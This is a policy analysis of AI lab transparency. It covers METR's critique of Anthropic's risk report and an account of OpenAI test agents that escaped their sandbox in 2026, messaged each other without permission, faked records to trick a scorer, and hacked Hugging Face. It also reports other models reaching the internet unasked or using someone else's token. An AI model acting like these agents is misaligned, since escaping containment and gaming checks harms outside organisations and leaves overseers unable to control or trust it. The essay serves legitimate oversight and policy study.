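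Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. If the methods could have missed a higher risk, not finding one is only weak evidence that the risk was low.

The internal version contained examples, which Anthropic had left out of the public one, that led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring is central to the last layer of Anthropic's argument, so members of the public who read all 186 pages carefully could still have been too optimistic about this safeguard.

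Anthropic's feedback before publication led only to minor changes, such as clearer wording. The company has since promised independent evaluators better access, and METR expects different terms for its future reviews. In October, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record more generally in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He listed its extensive reports and system cards among the safety measures it had taken at a commercial cost. That is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic discloses little, but it doesn't address METR's criticism of the evidence.

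### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR got much better access for a second review, which covered automated research. In its public risk report, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

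METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published wording was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but it presented an uncertain estimate as firmly below 2, which is more reassuring.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

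Outsiders can't check that judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable for anyone who thinks the race is already too fast, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. METR was able to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, and it warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

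### Documents that only governments see

SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California quarterly filings on internal use of their models, with a summary of each risk assessment but not the assessment itself. So officials may know that a lab rates the danger as low without seeing the test results behind the rating. The state's annual public report will cover incidents, so outsiders may learn nothing from these summaries.

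Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office a report on each model covered by the chapter, normally before they put the model on the European market. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers its risks acceptable, and includes the company's risk analysis and any reports from outside evaluators. Companies must publish a shortened version only if doing so is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

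| Document | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | One model, usually at release | The public |
| Anthropic's risk report | Its models up to a set date, including some unreleased ones | The public, with redactions |
| California summary | Catastrophic risk from internal use | State officials |
| EU model report | One model for the European market | The EU AI Office; a public summary in some cases |

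Governments could publish which labs had filed, and when, without revealing anything dangerous. If a lab skipped a quarter, outsiders would then have a warning sign.

### How to test whether the public version is enough

Labs publish far more about their products' faults than Boeing or BP did before their accidents. But most of the best examples come from Anthropic, and METR judged even Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It is hard to argue that companies that publish less already disclose enough. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers don't argue this, since their approach depends on governments verifying what companies disclose.

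Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks even verification is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that labs' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. An auditor can check whether a filter was running, but not whether a risk is "low". Cotra wants labs and outside investigators to publish much more raw evidence, so that other scientists can judge it and competitors can copy what works. Published evidence would also expose evaluators who were too friendly to the labs that gave them access.

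Independent experts could measure fairly cheaply how much the redactions in a risk report matter. They would read the public version and write down their estimates of a few specific things, such as the chance that the lab's monitoring would catch a model sabotaging its code, then read the private version and estimate again. If their average fell from 80% to 55%, the lab had withheld something important. If it hardly changed, the redactions were probably harmless.

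The direction of the changes would also help show why a lab made them. If it removed passages only to protect trade secrets, the private evidence should sometimes look better than the public version and sometimes worse. In both of METR's comparisons, on monitoring and on the speed of research, it looked worse. Two examples from a single report don't establish a pattern, especially since reviewers are more likely to mention a difference that worries them. Repeating the comparisons with every large lab would show whether the pattern holds.

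Comparing the two versions can't reveal incidents the lab itself has missed, such as the January break-in by Opus 4.6. To find those, reviewers would need a random sample of the raw transcripts. They could search it with their own tools and compare their findings with the lab's published list of incidents.

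## OpenAI's 2026 agent break-in: what outsiders knew and when

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, Hugging Face, outside researchers and the state of California have published accounts of the attack, so we can compare what people inside OpenAI knew with what outsiders could have known.

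### From May to November

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents hijack a German website | The public did not learn of OpenAI's link until September |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Some OpenAI staff |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but testing continues | OpenAI's on-call staff |
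| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, then resumes testing after repairs | OpenAI's security team |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent | The public |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | The public |
| 10 August | A California official says the law didn't require a report | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | The public |
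| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | The public |

The early dates come from OpenAI itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the managers who handled the July security incident didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that after an alert on 27 June, the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. Agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers two weeks later.

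Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public sign of the attack. The company had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder but didn't know which model was behind them. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an openly available model that had none. Neither possibility would have led a reader to suspect that the attack came from a lab's own test.

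On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI (2026) admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. It called the findings preliminary and described the test environment as "highly isolated". The announcement didn't mention the signs staff had seen in May and June. Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing, Fortune (2026) reported.

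Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. In either case, Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

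The German case took even longer to come out. Mission Local reports that in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. If OpenAI had known about the hijacking at the time and disclosed it immediately, outsiders would have had at least six weeks' warning that its agents could attack other people's systems.

### Why California didn't require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind the attack didn't cause. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer.

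Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the fourth category to the facts known in July:

| What the category requires | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
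| This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour | The test was for hacking assigned targets, not a real company | The attack began during a test of hacking ability |
| It demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Agents that can hack without direction could do more damage | Most improvements in AI increase possible harm, and this attack injured nobody and cost little |

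An incident must meet all three conditions. Arnold and Llerena thought the third was the hardest to meet and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

In August, outside investigators reported that some agents had faked parts of their own activity records, which strengthened the case on deception. But the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which may not count as the developer's "monitoring". OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot", which would help anyone arguing that it revealed a higher risk of catastrophe. So the law's wording leaves more room for doubt than Snow's answer did.

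KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the text better because it applies only to a test designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour.

The emergency office's spokesperson defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, because large companies face attempted break-ins all the time, and officials who received a report of each one could easily miss the serious cases. But legislators could require a report whenever a lab's own model breaks into another organisation, without requiring one for every stolen password.

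Arnold and Llerena propose a broad category for short reports that take little effort and narrower categories for disclosures that take more work. They also object that a lab may need a long investigation to decide whether a model was deceptive, even though a report is supposed to help start that investigation. Even if the attack had been reportable, the law would have required little more than its date and a brief summary, sent confidentially to the state.

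Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of incident reports can't show whether companies are complying.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises and took no payment, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

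OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the signs its staff had seen in May and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's research computers. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into computer systems, or how well OpenAI had investigated and planned its repairs. The alert of 27 June fell within the period, but the investigators couldn't judge whether staff should have stopped the test.

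Outsiders still learned from their report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were looking for solutions to the test, but the investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had impossible tasks, and the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions.

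OpenAI deserves some credit for the access it gave. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. The company invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300. But they couldn't run the internal model responsible for most of the attack. There was too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found no sign that its analysis was deceptive but couldn't rule that out.

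The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review future investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

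### Other labs, and OpenAI's request for a stricter law

Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

KQED had warned in July that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't mean they'd had no similar incidents. Meta's disclosure supported that warning and made OpenAI look less exceptional, although OpenAI's attack was much larger than a single agent's break-in.

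On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of agent attacks.

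OpenAI's definition would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover agents that only exchanged forbidden messages inside OpenAI, even though those messages were one of the earliest signs of trouble. A law meant to give early warning would need to cover some failures that haven't yet harmed anyone outside the lab.

OpenAI may also have a commercial motive for seeking more regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues that expensive rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had told Governor Newsom that young companies often couldn't absorb such costs. Kimura accepts that the stricter rules may be necessary anyway.

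### What the lawsuit added

State attorneys general could demand documents that the METR and Redwood investigators never saw. Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California served its own on 30 September.

California sued on 16 November under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

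OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, the public had heard about no more than a third of these incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, but readers of OpenAI's published list couldn't have known how many it left out.

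OpenAI told the Associated Press that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. It also said that it had published detailed findings and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's first point, but they don't explain why it continued testing after the alert of 27 June.

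California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it sued. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each organisation, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count violations very differently. The state also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and these could matter much more than the penalties.

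### The seven sources before 16 July

OpenAI's accounts, which leaked in June, contained nothing about the security of its tests. They showed rising research costs, which a critic might now see as a sign of haste, but a careful company growing quickly could have reported the same figures.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power was the closest substitute for a rate case. Reports in 2024 that the company had fallen far short of the pledge gave outsiders a reason to doubt its priorities, but didn't identify a particular danger.

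Government checks gave outsiders a slightly more specific signal. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that the government had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. Outsiders could infer that officials took the model's abilities seriously. But GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the rest were copies of an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a check on new products could have missed that model.

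The public could learn nothing from official incident records, because California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027. The German case would have been the most relevant entry in any public record, but no outsider knew that OpenAI was connected to it.

People who resigned from OpenAI had warned about its priorities, most clearly Jan Leike in 2024. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security employee, came much closer to describing this attack, but in comments KQED published after it happened. Herbert-Voss said that a focus of their work at OpenAI was the danger of models cheating their way through a lab's own infrastructure, and that the difficulty of defending against it was one reason for leaving.

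Safety frameworks provided a better signal at the time. In February, the Midas Project complained about missing safeguards, which OpenAI disputed. The complaint concerned a released product, not a test environment, but it gave readers a public reason to ask what would happen if one of OpenAI's models misbehaved.

Model documentation and independent tests gave the clearest warning about how agents behave. Anthropic's February system card described a model using someone else's access token to finish a job. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape an isolated system and send a message. The model did so and then, without being asked, found a way to reach the wider internet, KQED reports. Months before the attack, METR had also found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

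By 15 July, a careful outsider could have expected agents at some leading lab to break out of a test eventually, but had little reason to expect it at OpenAI that month. Outsiders could not have known that OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions since May.

OpenAI's staff had much better evidence, but it may have looked less clear to them at the time than it does now. The company admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts staff received that month and how many were harmless.

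### What the case means for the three views

Supporters of compulsory checks can point out that the specific warnings were all inside OpenAI, where no outsider had a right to look. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California safety bills, believes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, but the first signs that staff noticed came only about seven weeks before the attack, so an annual audit could easily have missed them. An auditor would have needed to see serious alerts as they happened and judge them better than OpenAI's own staff did.

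Hugging Face and OpenAI both published important facts without a legal order, and OpenAI then asked for a stricter law. This is encouraging for people who favor starting with disclosure, because it is roughly how evidence is supposed to lead to better rules. However, the evidence came only after another company had suffered a break-in, and OpenAI's voluntary list covered less than half of the incidents it later acknowledged to the state.

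The sceptics were right that the public records would give little specific warning. Power's argument about empty paperwork fits less well, because OpenAI's monitoring tool detected suspicious activity two weeks before agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and people then made the wrong decision about it. Better rules on who must review an alert and when a test must stop might have prevented the attack.

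One case can't show which approach would work best. No lab was under compulsory audits at the time, so OpenAI can't be compared with one that was, and we are studying its alerts because we already know what followed. The 80 or more incidents would be a better sample. If California or OpenAI published a short description of each, researchers could check how many followed an earlier alert, how long staff took to respond, and whether the incidents OpenAI kept private were less serious than the 27 it disclosed.
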